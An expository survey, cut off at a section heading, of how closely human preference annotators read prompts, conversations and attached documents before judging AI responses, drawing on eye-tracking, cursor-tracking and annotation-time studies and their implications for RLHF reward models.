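# How carefully preference annotators read prompts and long contexts before judging

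## What preference annotators are asked to read

Preference annotators compare responses from a language model and record which one is better. They may be hired workers or ordinary users judging replies to their own prompts. An annotator typically sees a prompt and two responses and picks one, and this choice is recorded as a preference label. Developers use these labels to compare finished models and to train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used for the first version of ChatGPT and many models since. Language models now produce many such labels, but Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

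How good a response is depends on its context, which includes the prompt, any earlier turns of the conversation and any attached document. Some annotators make context-grounded judgments, checking each response against the context before choosing. Others go by surface features, which anyone can see without checking the context, such as length, formatting, fluency or a confident tone. Both kinds of annotator may choose the same response, and their labels would then be identical.

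### From a choice to a training signal

The standard example is InstructGPT, an instruction-following model OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Hired annotators saw a prompt and ranked four to nine responses to it. Ranking nine responses produces 36 pairs, so misreading one prompt can affect 36 training comparisons. Today, annotators more commonly see two responses and a scale. Lambert describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales without one. However, developers often discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response the annotator preferred.

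Developers then train a reward model, a second model that learns to score responses so that its scores match the labels. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,\,y_1)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,\,y_1)} + e^{r_\theta(x,\,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_1) - r_\theta(x, y_2)\big)$$

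Here $x$ is the context, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses. The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", so the left side is the probability that an annotator prefers the first response, given the context. The reward model's score for a response is $r_\theta(x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. The letter $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for the first response gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%.

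Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, with $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one, it reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

If the reward model scores one response a point above the other and the annotator chose the higher-scored one, the loss is about 0.31. If the annotator chose the lower-scored one, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores toward the opposite order.

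In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. InstructGPT's training also included a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Variants of this process also depend on the labels. Some developers use the reward model only to pick the best of several responses, and direct preference optimization, a popular method, trains on the labels without a separate reward model.

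The formula treats every choice as made in light of the whole context, $x$, but the label doesn't record how much of it the annotator took in. When annotators choose without the context, the reward model is fitted to whatever made a response attractive without it. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) call this "effective partial observability", because all the information is on the screen but limits on time, attention or care leave the annotator in much the same position as if some of it were missing.

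### What is on the screen

Some prompts are a single line and quick to read, such as one of InstructGPT's illustrative examples, which asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm about a career. The responses then make up nearly all of the text. The items that de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) used in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, drawn from an existing helpfulness dataset, are still fairly short. They average 356 words, with 84 in the prompt and 142 and 130 in the two responses. The researchers left out the longest tenth of the dataset to reduce the burden on their annotators.

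Conversations give annotators more to read than single prompts do. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons collected for NVIDIA from more than 6,400 annotators. The average item has 3.5 turns of context totaling 2,638 characters, plus 1,695 characters for each response. The context is nearly four times as long as in the dataset's predecessor, where it averaged 711 characters, while responses are about 14% longer. Some items are much longer than average, though the researchers capped context at 2,000 words. Their guidelines tell annotators to judge only the final reply, but to judge it within the conversation and look for contradictions with earlier turns, which requires reading more than the user's last message.

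Answers to questions about an attached document are the hardest to judge. The prompt itself may be a single sentence, but a faithful answer and an invented one can look equally good to an annotator who hasn't read the document. Annotators for InstructGPT seldom faced this problem, because summarization, extraction and question answering from a supplied text made up less than 9% of the prompts in its comparison data. Casper and colleagues note that developers with a fixed budget must choose between collecting careful, efficient feedback and including long conversations, and that either choice leaves models less well aligned in long conversations.

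### The user who asked and the annotator who was hired

Users who compare two replies to their own prompt already know what they wanted and remember the earlier turns, but a hired annotator has to learn both from the text. OpenAI told InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors to infer the intent of whoever wrote the prompt and to skip the prompt if the task was very unclear. Its researchers acknowledged that the contractors "are not the users who generated the prompts" and might interpret a prompt differently from what its author meant.

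Research on emotion labels offers a rough parallel. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compares outsiders' labels for a text with the writer's own labels and finds a significant mismatch. The outsiders had the text but lacked the writer's knowledge. Careful reading narrows this kind of gap for a hired annotator but probably cannot close it.

Annotators sometimes write the prompts themselves. In an early interface from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, hired workers held a conversation with the model and chose between two replies as they went, so they were judging answers to their own prompts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset in which annotators wrote some prompts and were given others. Lambert lists as an open question whether people judge replies to their own prompts better than others would, since they may reward sycophancy,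 that is, replies that flatter them or agree with what they already believe. They also may not know the documents they include in their prompts. For example, a person who uploads a lease and asks about the notice period may be asking because they have not read the lease.

### Three questions inside "did they read it?"

Whether an annotator looked at a text, whether they understood it and whether it affected their choice are separate questions that need different evidence. An annotator might look at every line of a lease and miss the exception in the notice clause. Another might understand the exception and still pick the response with the neater headings.

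Looking is the easiest to measure. When people read, their eyes pause to take in a few letters (a fixation), then jump to the next spot (a saccade). Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded both with an eye tracker while 24 people compared responses, and calculated measures such as the number of fixations on each word and the total time spent on it. A cheaper method blurs the text and reveals only the part under the mouse cursor. De Langis and colleagues used this method to calculate word coverage, the share of words on which the cursor rested for at least 160 milliseconds.

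Full coverage is too strict a standard for annotators, because even careful readers barely pause on words like "a" and "the", which leaves their coverage well short of 100%. Low coverage may mean carelessness, or it may mean that one response was plainly worse and the annotator had seen enough to judge. The location of the unread words therefore matters, and in this study annotators disproportionately skipped the ends of responses. Annotation times are a cruder measure, since a very short time can rule out a full reading but a long one may include interruptions.

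Measuring whether people understood what they read requires a test. In *Text Skimming*, Duggan and Payne (2009) gave readers statements about a text they had just seen and asked which were true. Some statements concerned important ideas, some concerned minor details, and some were inferences that required specific information from the text. The nearest equivalent in annotation is the gold question, an item with a known answer mixed in with the ordinary ones, provided that nobody can answer it from the responses alone. People can do poorly on such tests even when they have the text and enough time to read it. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries they were checking.

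Researchers have to change the context to learn whether it affected the choice. If annotators choose the same response after a researcher removes the document, or alters the fact that decides between the two responses, the document had little effect on their choice. Even precise eye-tracking cannot settle this. Written explanations help a little. Wang and colleagues required a justification of 10 to 50 words for every choice, but an annotator can write a plausible reason after choosing on other grounds. Patterns in finished datasets, such as a preference for longer responses, are at most weak evidence, because the longer response is sometimes better.

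Dataset papers most often report inter-annotator agreement, which was about 73% for InstructGPT's annotators. This figure doesn't measure how carefully annotators read, because two people who ignore the prompt can still agree if they both like bullet points.

### Skimming and satisficing

Skimming means reading only part of a text, or reading too fast to take in the details. *So Much to Read, So Little Time* (Rayner, Schotter and colleagues, 2016) reports that people skim at two to four times normal reading speed, with lower comprehension. Duggan and Payne found that this loss is uneven when they gave 32 students about half the time they needed to read articles of some 3,000 words. Students who skimmed a whole article remembered more of its important ideas than students who read half of it at normal speed, but did no better on minor details or inferences. In a second experiment, skimming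 had no advantage over reading half of every paragraph. None of these students was comparing AI responses, but the result is worrying for annotation because a wrong date or a dropped condition is the sort of detail that separates two fluent answers.

Duggan and Payne explain skimming as a form of satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. They say a reader continues through a passage while it yields enough new information, then jumps to the start of the next. The economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in the 1950s, and the survey researcher Jon Krosnick applied it to questionnaires in 1991. Answering a survey question properly takes four steps: understanding it, retrieving what one knows, forming a judgment and selecting a response. Respondents who satisfice shorten or skip some of these steps to save effort, according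 to the summary of the theory in *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025). Krosnick attributed satisficing to the difficulty of the task and the respondent's motivation and ability, as *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recounts.

The idea of satisficing is easy to apply to annotation, perhaps too easy. *Cascading Biases* (2022) applies it to annotators who write reading-comprehension questions, and treats spending little time and effort as a likely sign of it. But an annotator can read every word and still satisfice by settling for the first difference that seems to justify a choice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, suggest a test that doesn't involve reading, which is to randomize the order of presentation and check whether the answers follow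 it. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), a study of people who did online piecework over long periods, found satisficing in only a small portion of them.

### How long a full reading takes

Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found an average silent reading speed of 238 words per minute for English non-fiction. Most adults read between 175 and 300. The average is plausible given how eyes work, since about four fixations a second, each taking in about seven letters, comes to roughly 280 words per minute.

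Developers measure long contexts in tokens, the chunks of text that a language model processes. The table uses the common rule of thumb that a token is three-quarters of an English word. The second row is an average item from the general-purpose part of HelpSteer3-Preference, assuming six characters per word, including the space.

| Text | Words | At 238 words per minute | Range for most adults | Skimming, 2 to 4 times faster |
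|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short item, prompt and two responses | 350 | 1.5 minutes | 1.2 to 2 minutes | 22 to 44 seconds |
| Conversation and two responses | 1,000 | 4.2 minutes | 3.3 to 5.7 minutes | 1 to 2 minutes |
| 5,000-token passage | 3,750 | 16 minutes | 12.5 to 21 minutes | 4 to 8 minutes |
| 100,000-token context | 75,000 | 5 hours 15 minutes | 4 hours 10 minutes to 7 hours 10 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes |

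A conscientious annotator can read a 350-word item in full many times a day. A 5,000-token passage takes about a quarter of an hour to read, not counting the responses, so an annotator with a limit of a few minutes has to skim or search it. Reading a 100,000-token context takes most of a working day and yields one label.

These times are low estimates because they cover a single reading and leave out time for going back to the source, weighing the responses or writing a justification. People reading English as a second language also take longer. Memory is another constraint. In *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025), many annotators reported feeling lost when they had to read and compare long responses.

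Some judgments don't need a full reading. *Ref-Long* (2025), a test of whether models can find references within long inputs, includes a trial with two PhD students on inputs of about 24,000 tokens, or 18,000 words. They averaged 124 seconds per task and got most of the tasks right. Reading every word would have required more than 8,000 words per minute, so they must have searched instead. Searching works when the question specifies what to look for, but an annotator judging a summary of the same input has no such guide, and a point the summary missed could be anywhere in the text.

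## Eye-tracking and mouse-tracking studies of annotators at work

A few research teams have recorded where people look or move the cursor while they judge the output of AI systems. The largest of these studies to cover text comparisons produced PreferRead, a dataset that de Langis and colleagues collected with their cursor method. It covers 1,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset of helpfulness judgments, with three annotators for each. The researchers used Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, to recruit 300 native English speakers with an approval rating of at least 95% for earlier work. They paid each person $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons.

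The two responses appeared in random order below the prompt, with the text blurred except around the cursor, and annotators could reread anything before choosing. Their instructions asked them to read as normally as possible, but also to read the dialogue and both responses carefully. Because of that instruction, and because they could see the page react to their cursor, they probably read more carefully than annotators working through a long queue.

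### How much of the text annotators read

Word coverage averaged 59% for prompts and 55% for responses. The gap was statistically significant but small. Prompts were also shorter than responses, which may have made them easier to cover. Still, these annotators did not neglect the prompt in favor of the responses.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found something similar with a laboratory eye tracker. Their participants did not fixate on 51% of the words in the responses they judged, although the responses averaged only 58 words and every participant had at least a master's degree. Neither team had people read the same texts without judging them, so it is unclear how many of these unfixated words reflect ordinary reading and how many reflect skimming.

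In PreferRead, annotators were more likely to skip the end of a response they went on to reject. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in rejected responses and 15.6 in chosen ones. (These counts must treat words as read more readily than the word coverage measure does, since 45% of a 130-word response would be nearly 60 words.) De Langis and colleagues conjecture that annotators often recognize the worse response early and stop reading. This saves effort and does little harm when one response is plainly bad, but annotators who stop early may miss the only correct figure in the last line of a response that opens clumsily, or an error at the end of a fluent one.

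Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, studied people judging answers to their own questions. Their dataset, IFLLM, covers 1,336 tasks by 59 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. The workers picked a Wikipedia topic they wanted to know more about, asked at least three questions and rated the answers. Meanwhile, a webcam estimated where they were looking, and the website logged their mouse movements. In 695 tasks they compared two answers side by side, and in the rest they saw one answer at a time.

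These annotators also gave most of their attention to the early part of an answer. On average, they reached the end of short answers quickly and then reread them, but lingered near the top of long ones. Individual gaze records varied widely, however. When the researchers sorted them into typical patterns, some showed steady reading to the end, others showed reading up to a point and then turning back, and one group showed people barely reading the answer at all.

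This last group is surprising because these workers had asked the questions themselves and the researchers had already cleaned the data. Of the 83 original workers, 39 fell below the researchers' thresholds for time spent looking at the answers or for the share of characters viewed. The researchers removed 24 people after checking the workers' written summaries of their conversations, so the raw data probably contained more people who barely read. However, the workers were asking questions because the job required it, and some may have cared little about the answers. A webcam that loses track of someone's face can also make it look as if they weren't reading.

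Some apparent reading habits depend on screen layout. Annotators went through the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one. They focused on the opening words of the right-hand answer and on text slightly further down in the left-hand one. Rearranging the same two answers on the screen could therefore change which sentences annotators looked at most.

### Going back to the prompt

De Langis and colleagues found that annotators returned to the prompt in 26.1% of comparisons, to the response they rejected in 25.4% and to the response they chose in 38.4%. They write in their abstract that annotators "rarely revisit the prompt", but "rarely" is too strong, since annotators did so in about one comparison in four, slightly more often than they returned to the rejected response.

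A return visit may have covered as few as three words, though, because the researchers counted any return of at least one second and annotators spent about a third of a second on each word. That may be enough to check a name or a number. In the other three-quarters of comparisons, annotators relied on their memory of their first reading. This is no problem for a one-line question, but some prompts ran to 231 words and included earlier turns of a conversation. The overall rate doesn't show whether annotators went back more often when they had more to remember.

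Which part of the prompt annotators read also matters. In one conversation about how many egg yolks to eat, the annotator spent longer on the user's questions than on the assistant's rambling earlier reply. This is a single example, but an annotator who always read this way could cover much of the prompt and still miss a contradiction between the new response and an earlier one.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues showed participants a fixed sequence of screens. Participants read the prompt on its own, decided whether they knew enough to judge the responses, and then read and rated each response in turn before choosing between them. They therefore had to judge from memory. The published reading measures cover only the responses.

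One indirect piece of evidence suggests that the prompt affected how these participants read. Their reading times matched the attention patterns of three reward models (the weight each word receives in a model's internal calculations) more closely when the models processed the prompt with the response than when they processed the response alone. This evidence is weak, because adding text to a model's input can change its attention for many reasons.

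People evaluating translations spend much more of their time on the context. In *How do Humans Evaluate Machine Translation*, Guzmán, Abdelali and colleagues (2015) tracked the eyes of 20 people as they scored English translations of Spanish sentences from 0 to 100. Half of the evaluators knew Spanish. Depending on the layout, evaluators saw the translation with the Spanish source, with a human-written reference translation, or with both. The source and the reference each came with the surrounding sentences. Evaluators spent 74% to 93% of their focused time on the source and reference, and the rest on the translation they were scoring.

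Much of this imbalance probably reflects the amount of text on the screen. An evaluator who gave every sentence equal time would spend 25% of it on the translation when the screen showed one translated sentence and three source sentences, and 14% when the reference was added, for seven sentences in all. Evaluators who knew no Spanish came close to these shares in two of the three layouts, while bilingual evaluators spent less time on the translation than these shares in every layout. Still, all of these groups read the context. They had good reason to, since a translation is hard to score without something to compare it with. The researchers had also turned the task into a game, telling evaluators after each item how close they had come to a precomputed score.

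Annotators can look at a text for a long time without properly understanding it. The evaluators who knew no Spanish spent 63% of their time on the Spanish text, even when they had an English reference. The researchers suggest that these evaluators were matching names, numbers and dates. In eye-tracking data, this looks like thorough reading of the source.

Evaluators took longest when they saw both the source and the reference, yet they spent the least time on the translation in that layout, about 2.9 seconds compared with roughly 4.4 in the others. Guzmán and colleagues also found that evaluators who didn't know Spanish scored most consistently when they saw only the reference, and recommended using such evaluators and hiding the source. This advice is questionable, because scores can be consistent but wrong, and an evaluator who sees only the reference cannot notice where it departs from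 the source. Bilingual evaluators were least consistent when they saw only the reference. Everyone also completed the layouts in the same order, so practice may explain some of the differences.

Annotators who judge images may also spend a good deal of time reading the prompt. *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) tracked the gaze of 30 people as they made 1,800 choices between two AI-generated images for a written prompt. A choice took 11 seconds on average, but people looked at the two images together for only about 4.4 seconds. Reading the prompt probably took up much of the remaining time, while eye movements, blinks and lost tracking account for some of it. The researchers tracked gaze on the prompt area but did not report how long people looked there.

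### Chosen and rejected responses

The findings seem to conflict on whether annotators read the preferred or the rejected response more closely. In PreferRead and IFLLM, annotators read further into the response they preferred. But Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found more fixations and more reading time per word on rejected responses, with differences of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Both findings can be true of the same annotator, because someone can read less of a response but spend longer on each word. Suppose an annotator compares two 100-word responses. They read 90 words of the first at 0.25 seconds each, for a total of 22.5 seconds. They then read 60 words of the second at 0.4 seconds each, for a total of 24 seconds, because they puzzle over an odd claim before giving up. The annotator has read more of the first response but spent more time per word on the second, even when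 the average includes skipped words (0.24 seconds versus 0.225).

The two sets of figures also come from different tasks. PreferRead's annotators could abandon a response as soon as they had decided, whereas OASST-ETC's had to rate each short response on its own screen before choosing. The labels differ too. In PreferRead, the "chosen" response is the one the tracked annotator picked. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues kept the original dataset's labels, so a "rejected" response in their analysis may be one that its reader preferred.

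Length may also explain some of the difference. The chosen responses in OASST-ETC were much longer than the rejected ones, and people may spend less time per word as a text gets longer. The wording of the responses probably also played a part. A model that predicts reading times from the text alone also predicted more time per word on rejected responses, though the difference was smaller than in human reading. Among pairs on which all three participants had agreed, the predicted difference was no longer statistically significant, but the difference in human reading remained, so the wording does not seem to be the whole explanation.

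In IFLLM, Chang and colleagues found that the further a worker read into an answer, the more likely they were to prefer it, although the effect leveled off when they had read very little or nearly everything. Models that saw only the question and the two answers predicted the workers' preferences about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A model that used gaze and mouse movement, along with a few simple text features such as length, was right 64% of the time. The researchers attribute the text-only models' poor results to the quality of the answers, which came from widely used models and rarely contained errors obvious to someone new to the topic.

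Time spent looking is a less reliable clue. In *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 38 students reading pairs of AI-written texts averaging 65 words. The students read the two texts in turn, then rated them. They spent more time per pixel and made more backward eye jumps on texts they rated higher, but their total fixation time was longer on texts they rated lower. The researchers had predicted that better texts would be read faster, and they describe the time-per-pixel result as support for this, although it points to the opposite.

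Together, the three eye measures explained only about 10% of the variation in ratings, which came from an existing dataset rather than from the students. In a separate test on the students' own clear preferences, adding eye measures to a text-based model raised its accuracy from 60% to 64%. He and colleagues report no measure of how anyone read the prompts behind the texts.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that people choosing between images looked slightly longer at the one they chose (2.30 seconds versus 2.13) and returned to it more often. They also observed a gaze cascade. People divided their looking about evenly between the images until roughly one second before they answered, then shifted toward the one they were about to choose. By the moment of decision, they were looking at that image about 80% of the time. Which image they looked at first did not predict their choice.

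These studies don't show whether liking a response makes people read more of it or reading more makes them like it. Both are plausible. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which steering people's attention toward an option influenced their choice. If the same happens with text, a response with a strong opening could benefit from both the good impression it makes and the extra reading it receives. Testing this would require controlling how much of each response annotators see, but all of these studies let people look where they liked.

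### Re-reading, looping and agreement

PreferRead's annotators often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their choices matched the original dataset's labels 59% of the time. De Langis and colleagues looked for reading habits that separated annotators who agreed from those who did not.

Re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed, while looping, which means going back and forth between the two responses, was more common among those who disagreed. Looping always involves some re-reading, but the two habits probably reflect different stages of a decision. Most re-reading seems to have been a final check, since in 74% of the cases where annotators re-read anything, the last section they returned to was the response they chose. Annotators who make this check may already have a favorite, which others are likely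 to share if the pair is clear-cut. Annotators loop when they have no favorite, so two responses that are hard to separate will produce both more looping and more disagreement.

The other results fit this account. Annotators who disagreed moved between sections slightly more often, 2.56 times compared with 2.42, where a single pass through the prompt and both responses takes two moves. They also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. These differences are small and probably have more to do with the difficulty of the pair than with the annotator's care. However, looping did not depend simply on how similar the two responses were in meaning, at least judging by re-reading in general, which showed no relationship with similarity.

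The image study supports the link between switching and doubt more directly, because Papadopoulos and colleagues asked people after each choice how confident they were. People switched between the images 0.38 times per second when their confidence was low and 0.31 times per second when it was high. Because this is a rate, longer viewing times alone cannot explain the difference. The number of switches identified high-confidence choices with 66% accuracy, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing the more common category.

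Coverage, by contrast, had no detectable relationship with agreement, averaging 58% among annotators who agreed and 57% among those who disagreed. De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm annotation quality, but agreement doesn't show that a label is right. Two opposite effects could also cancel out in these averages. Annotators who cover less of the text out of carelessness would agree less often, while those who cover less because the pair is easy would agree more often.

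A better test would use pairs in which the decisive fact comes near the end of a response or in an easily overlooked part of the prompt. Researchers could then compare the choices of annotators who reached that fact with those of annotators who did not. PreferRead suggests a similar remedy, which is to ask comprehension questions about the later part of each response. The study did not include such questions, so its data cannot show whether annotators understood the words their cursors passed over.

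### How accurate cursor and webcam tracking are

*Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)* (2024) introduced the cursor method as a way to collect reading times for individual words, and includes two sets of validation experiments. According to *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (2025), which uses the same method, its measures correlate strongly with those from eye trackers. This supports using it to identify which words in a sentence slow people down.

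However, De Langis and colleagues note that earlier psychology studies using the method required people to read only one or two sentences, far less than their own annotation items. Blurred text also makes skimming harder, because finding a heading or a number requires moving the mouse and waiting for words to come into focus, rather than just glancing down the page. This might lead annotators to give up sooner or force people who would normally skim to read line by line. In a pilot survey, 20 of 68 participants mentioned the mouse tracking. Seven complained, mainly that it slowed them down, while eight were positive, and some of these felt that the small window of clear text helped them concentrate.

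The reading times in PreferRead suggest that having to reveal text with the cursor slowed people down. If the reported figures cover every word in a response, they correspond to about 180 to 190 words per minute, well below the 238 that Brysbaert found for ordinary silent reading. The coverage figures may also be somewhat too low, because the cursor reveals a small region of text and an annotator can read a word next to the one it is resting on. The coverage percentages are therefore better for comparing parts of the text than for estimating how much annotators read in everyday work.

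Webcams can track reading without altering the text, but they are less precise. *WebQAmGaze* (2023) compares webcam recordings with laboratory recordings of people reading the same texts. The webcam data showed longer reading times and slightly more fixations, particularly for English and Spanish, but the relative time spent on different words was significantly correlated between the two methods. Webcams may therefore be adequate for finding which parts of a text get the most attention, but they are poor at measuring exactly how long someone looked at a word. The PreferRead researchers decided against webcams because of their unreliable calibration and low frame rate.

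Chang and colleagues tried to compensate with large type, wide line spacing and a minimum calibration accuracy of 70%, but noise still seems to have been a problem. Adding webcam gaze to mouse and text features raised the accuracy of their predictions of workers' preferences from 63% to 64%. But when they used the predictions to train eight small language models, the models' scores from an AI judge rose by 0.19 points on a ten-point scale with gaze included and by 0.35 without it. The researchers suspect that the version with gaze overfitted to noise in the webcam data.

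Ordinary mouse movements, without any blurring, are a cheaper alternative, but they don't always track reading. In IFLLM, the mouse followed the eyes closely when an answer was long enough to need scrolling. The correlation was weak for short answers, because people could read them without touching the mouse. A company that logged mouse movements could learn something about how far its annotators got through a long response, but it could infer almost nothing from an idle cursor beside a short one.

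### Short texts and little data on prompts

The table compares what each team recorded. Only the team in the first row directly measured how annotators read a prompt before choosing between AI-written responses.

| Study | People | What they judged | Tracking method | Reading of the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Langis and colleagues | 300 | Two responses averaging 130 to 142 words | Cursor over blurred text | Coverage of the prompt and return visits |
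| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | 24 | Two responses averaging 58 words | Laboratory eye tracker | Not reported; prompt on an earlier screen |
| Chang and colleagues | 59 | Answers to their own questions, some long enough to scroll | Webcam and mouse | Not reported |
| He and colleagues | 38 | Two texts averaging 65 words | Laboratory eye tracker | Not reported |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | 30 | Two images | Laboratory eye tracker | Prompt area tracked, but no reading time reported |
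| Guzmán and colleagues | 20 | One translated sentence | Eye tracker | Share of time on source and reference |

Reading is easier to track with short texts, so most of the teams limited the length of their material. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues kept only prompts and responses that suited their display, and He and colleagues excluded any text that would not fit on one screen. PreferRead used longer items but left out the longest tenth, and even its longest prompt takes only about a minute to read. These choices excluded the items that annotators have the most reason to skim. The IFLLM workers saw longer answers, but the context was mostly a conversation they had just had.

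Annotators read less toward the end of a response, and this decline might be steeper in a long document. Or they might search the document for the passage they need, in which case they would read very little of it but could still make the right choice. To tell these apart, researchers would have to track people judging answers about a document of several thousand words and record whether they reached the passage that settles the question. None of these six teams attempted this.

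## What annotation times show about reading

Annotation times are easier to collect than eye movements, because any website can record when an annotator opens an item and submits an answer. They can also cover every item in a dataset, including the long ones that the eye-tracking studies left out, but few developers publish them. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that standard preference datasets do not yet log response times, and urges developers to start. Much of the evidence therefore comes from small academic studies, some of which asked people to rate one text at a time rather than choose between two.

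### Correcting the clock

Task times recorded on Amazon Mechanical Turk can overstate how long workers spend reading, because a worker can accept several tasks at once and the clock runs on all of them. In *STORIUM* (2020), a study of AI-assisted story writing, the platform reported an average of ten minutes per rating, more than enough time to read everything. But the gaps between submissions showed that workers were accepting several tasks, waiting a few minutes and then submitting them in quick succession. From the median gap, the researchers concluded that most workers had not read the context. *The Next Chapter* (2023) reports one worker's account that many people install browser plugins to hoard tasks in this way.

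*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) applied the same correction to another set of story ratings. The platform recorded an average of 360 seconds per story for one worker, but the gaps between that worker's submissions averaged 22 seconds, with a median of 13.

This correction can underestimate the time spent on each task. Suppose a worker opens five tasks, spends a minute reading and rating each one, and then submits all five within 20 seconds. The platform logs about five minutes per task, and the typical gap between submissions is five seconds, but the worker spent one minute on each. The mean gap is safer over a long session because it includes the waits between batches. For the worker discussed before this example, even the mean gap was only 22 seconds.

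Researchers can measure task times more accurately by recording activity on the page itself. Rzeszotarski and Kittur (2011), in *Instrumenting the Crowd*, logged how long workers had the task in front of them and compared this with Mechanical Turk's times. The two differed by an average of 21 seconds on a word-sorting task that took 73 seconds, and by 37 seconds on a reading task that took about six minutes. The gaps varied because workers had accepted a few tasks and then left them untouched for a long time.

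Breaks are a separate problem, which researchers usually handle by removing very long times. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), which covers preferences between pieces of music, excludes 8 of its 8,054 listening times because they exceed 500 seconds and probably come from idle pages. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) dropped times that differed from the median by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the data.

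Neither rule does much to filter out rushed answers. If the median is 300 seconds and the middle half of the times runs from 200 to 500, the second rule removes only times above 750 seconds or below minus 150, so a five-second answer would stay in the data.

### From time to reading speed

With a cleaned time and a word count, it is possible to calculate how fast an annotator must have read to get through everything:

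$$v = \frac{W}{T - D}$$

Here $W$ is the number of words on the screen, $T$ is the total time in minutes, and $D$ is the time spent on anything other than reading, such as deciding and filling in the form. Researchers rarely know $D$, but setting it to zero gives the lowest speed at which the annotator could have read the whole text. If even this speed is implausibly high, the annotator must have skipped or skimmed something. If this speed is low, they had time to read everything but may not have done so.

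*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports both annotation times and text lengths. Seven annotators each compared 60 pairs of stories and rated them on six dimensions. Each story was about 450 words long, or about 900 words per pair. The median time per pair was 5.2 minutes, or 173 words per minute, which is well below Brysbaert's average reading speed of 238. Someone reading at that average speed would have had about 1.4 minutes left for the ratings.

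The fastest annotator took a median of 108 seconds per pair, which implies a reading speed of 500 words per minute even if the ratings took no time. If the ratings took 30 seconds, the speed rises to nearly 700. Both speeds fall within the range that Rayner and colleagues give for skimming. At 300 words per minute, the top of the range for most adults, the annotator would have read only 540 of the 900 words. Another version of *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* describes the stories as roughly 500 words each, which would make the implied speeds higher still.

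The researchers kept this annotator's ratings, attributing the speed to extensive training in high-volume reading and literary analysis. They also recalculated their results leaving out one annotator at a time, and dropping the fastest changed the results about as much as dropping some of the much slower ones. This is reassuring about the overall findings, but it is weak evidence that the annotator read the stories, because someone who judged by the opening paragraphs and the prose style could also produce ratings that look ordinary in total.

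Annotators can spend substantial time deciding. In *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026), ten volunteers compared pairs of charts, each with an analytical question. They rated each chart separately before choosing, and averaged 148 seconds per pair despite having little text to read. If the story annotators had also spent 148 seconds on everything besides reading, their median implied reading speed would rise from 173 to about 330 words per minute. This is only an illustration, because charts and stories are so different, but it shows that some annotators could be skimming even when the average speed looks comfortable.

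The calculation is more worrying when there is a source document to read. CH-Wang and colleagues asked annotators to compare two long responses to a question about a document. Each comparison took an average of 419 seconds (marking good and bad passages added only 36 seconds). Annotators highlighted about 415 words per response, so unless the highlights often overlapped, a pair of responses had at least 830 words. Reading those at average speed takes three and a half minutes. In the remaining three and a half minutes, an annotator could read about 830 words of the document but would have no time to think.

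That might cover a Yelp review or a short news article, but the documents also included Wikipedia pages and research papers on AI. The average combines all four types, so annotators may have spent longer on the papers. Still, when CH-Wang and colleagues explain why the comparisons were slow, they mention careful reading of the question and both responses, but not of the document.

Differences in length also make it hard to compare annotators. De Langis and colleagues therefore balanced the items in PreferRead so that each annotator's comparisons averaged 300 to 350 words.

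### Stories rated in 13 seconds

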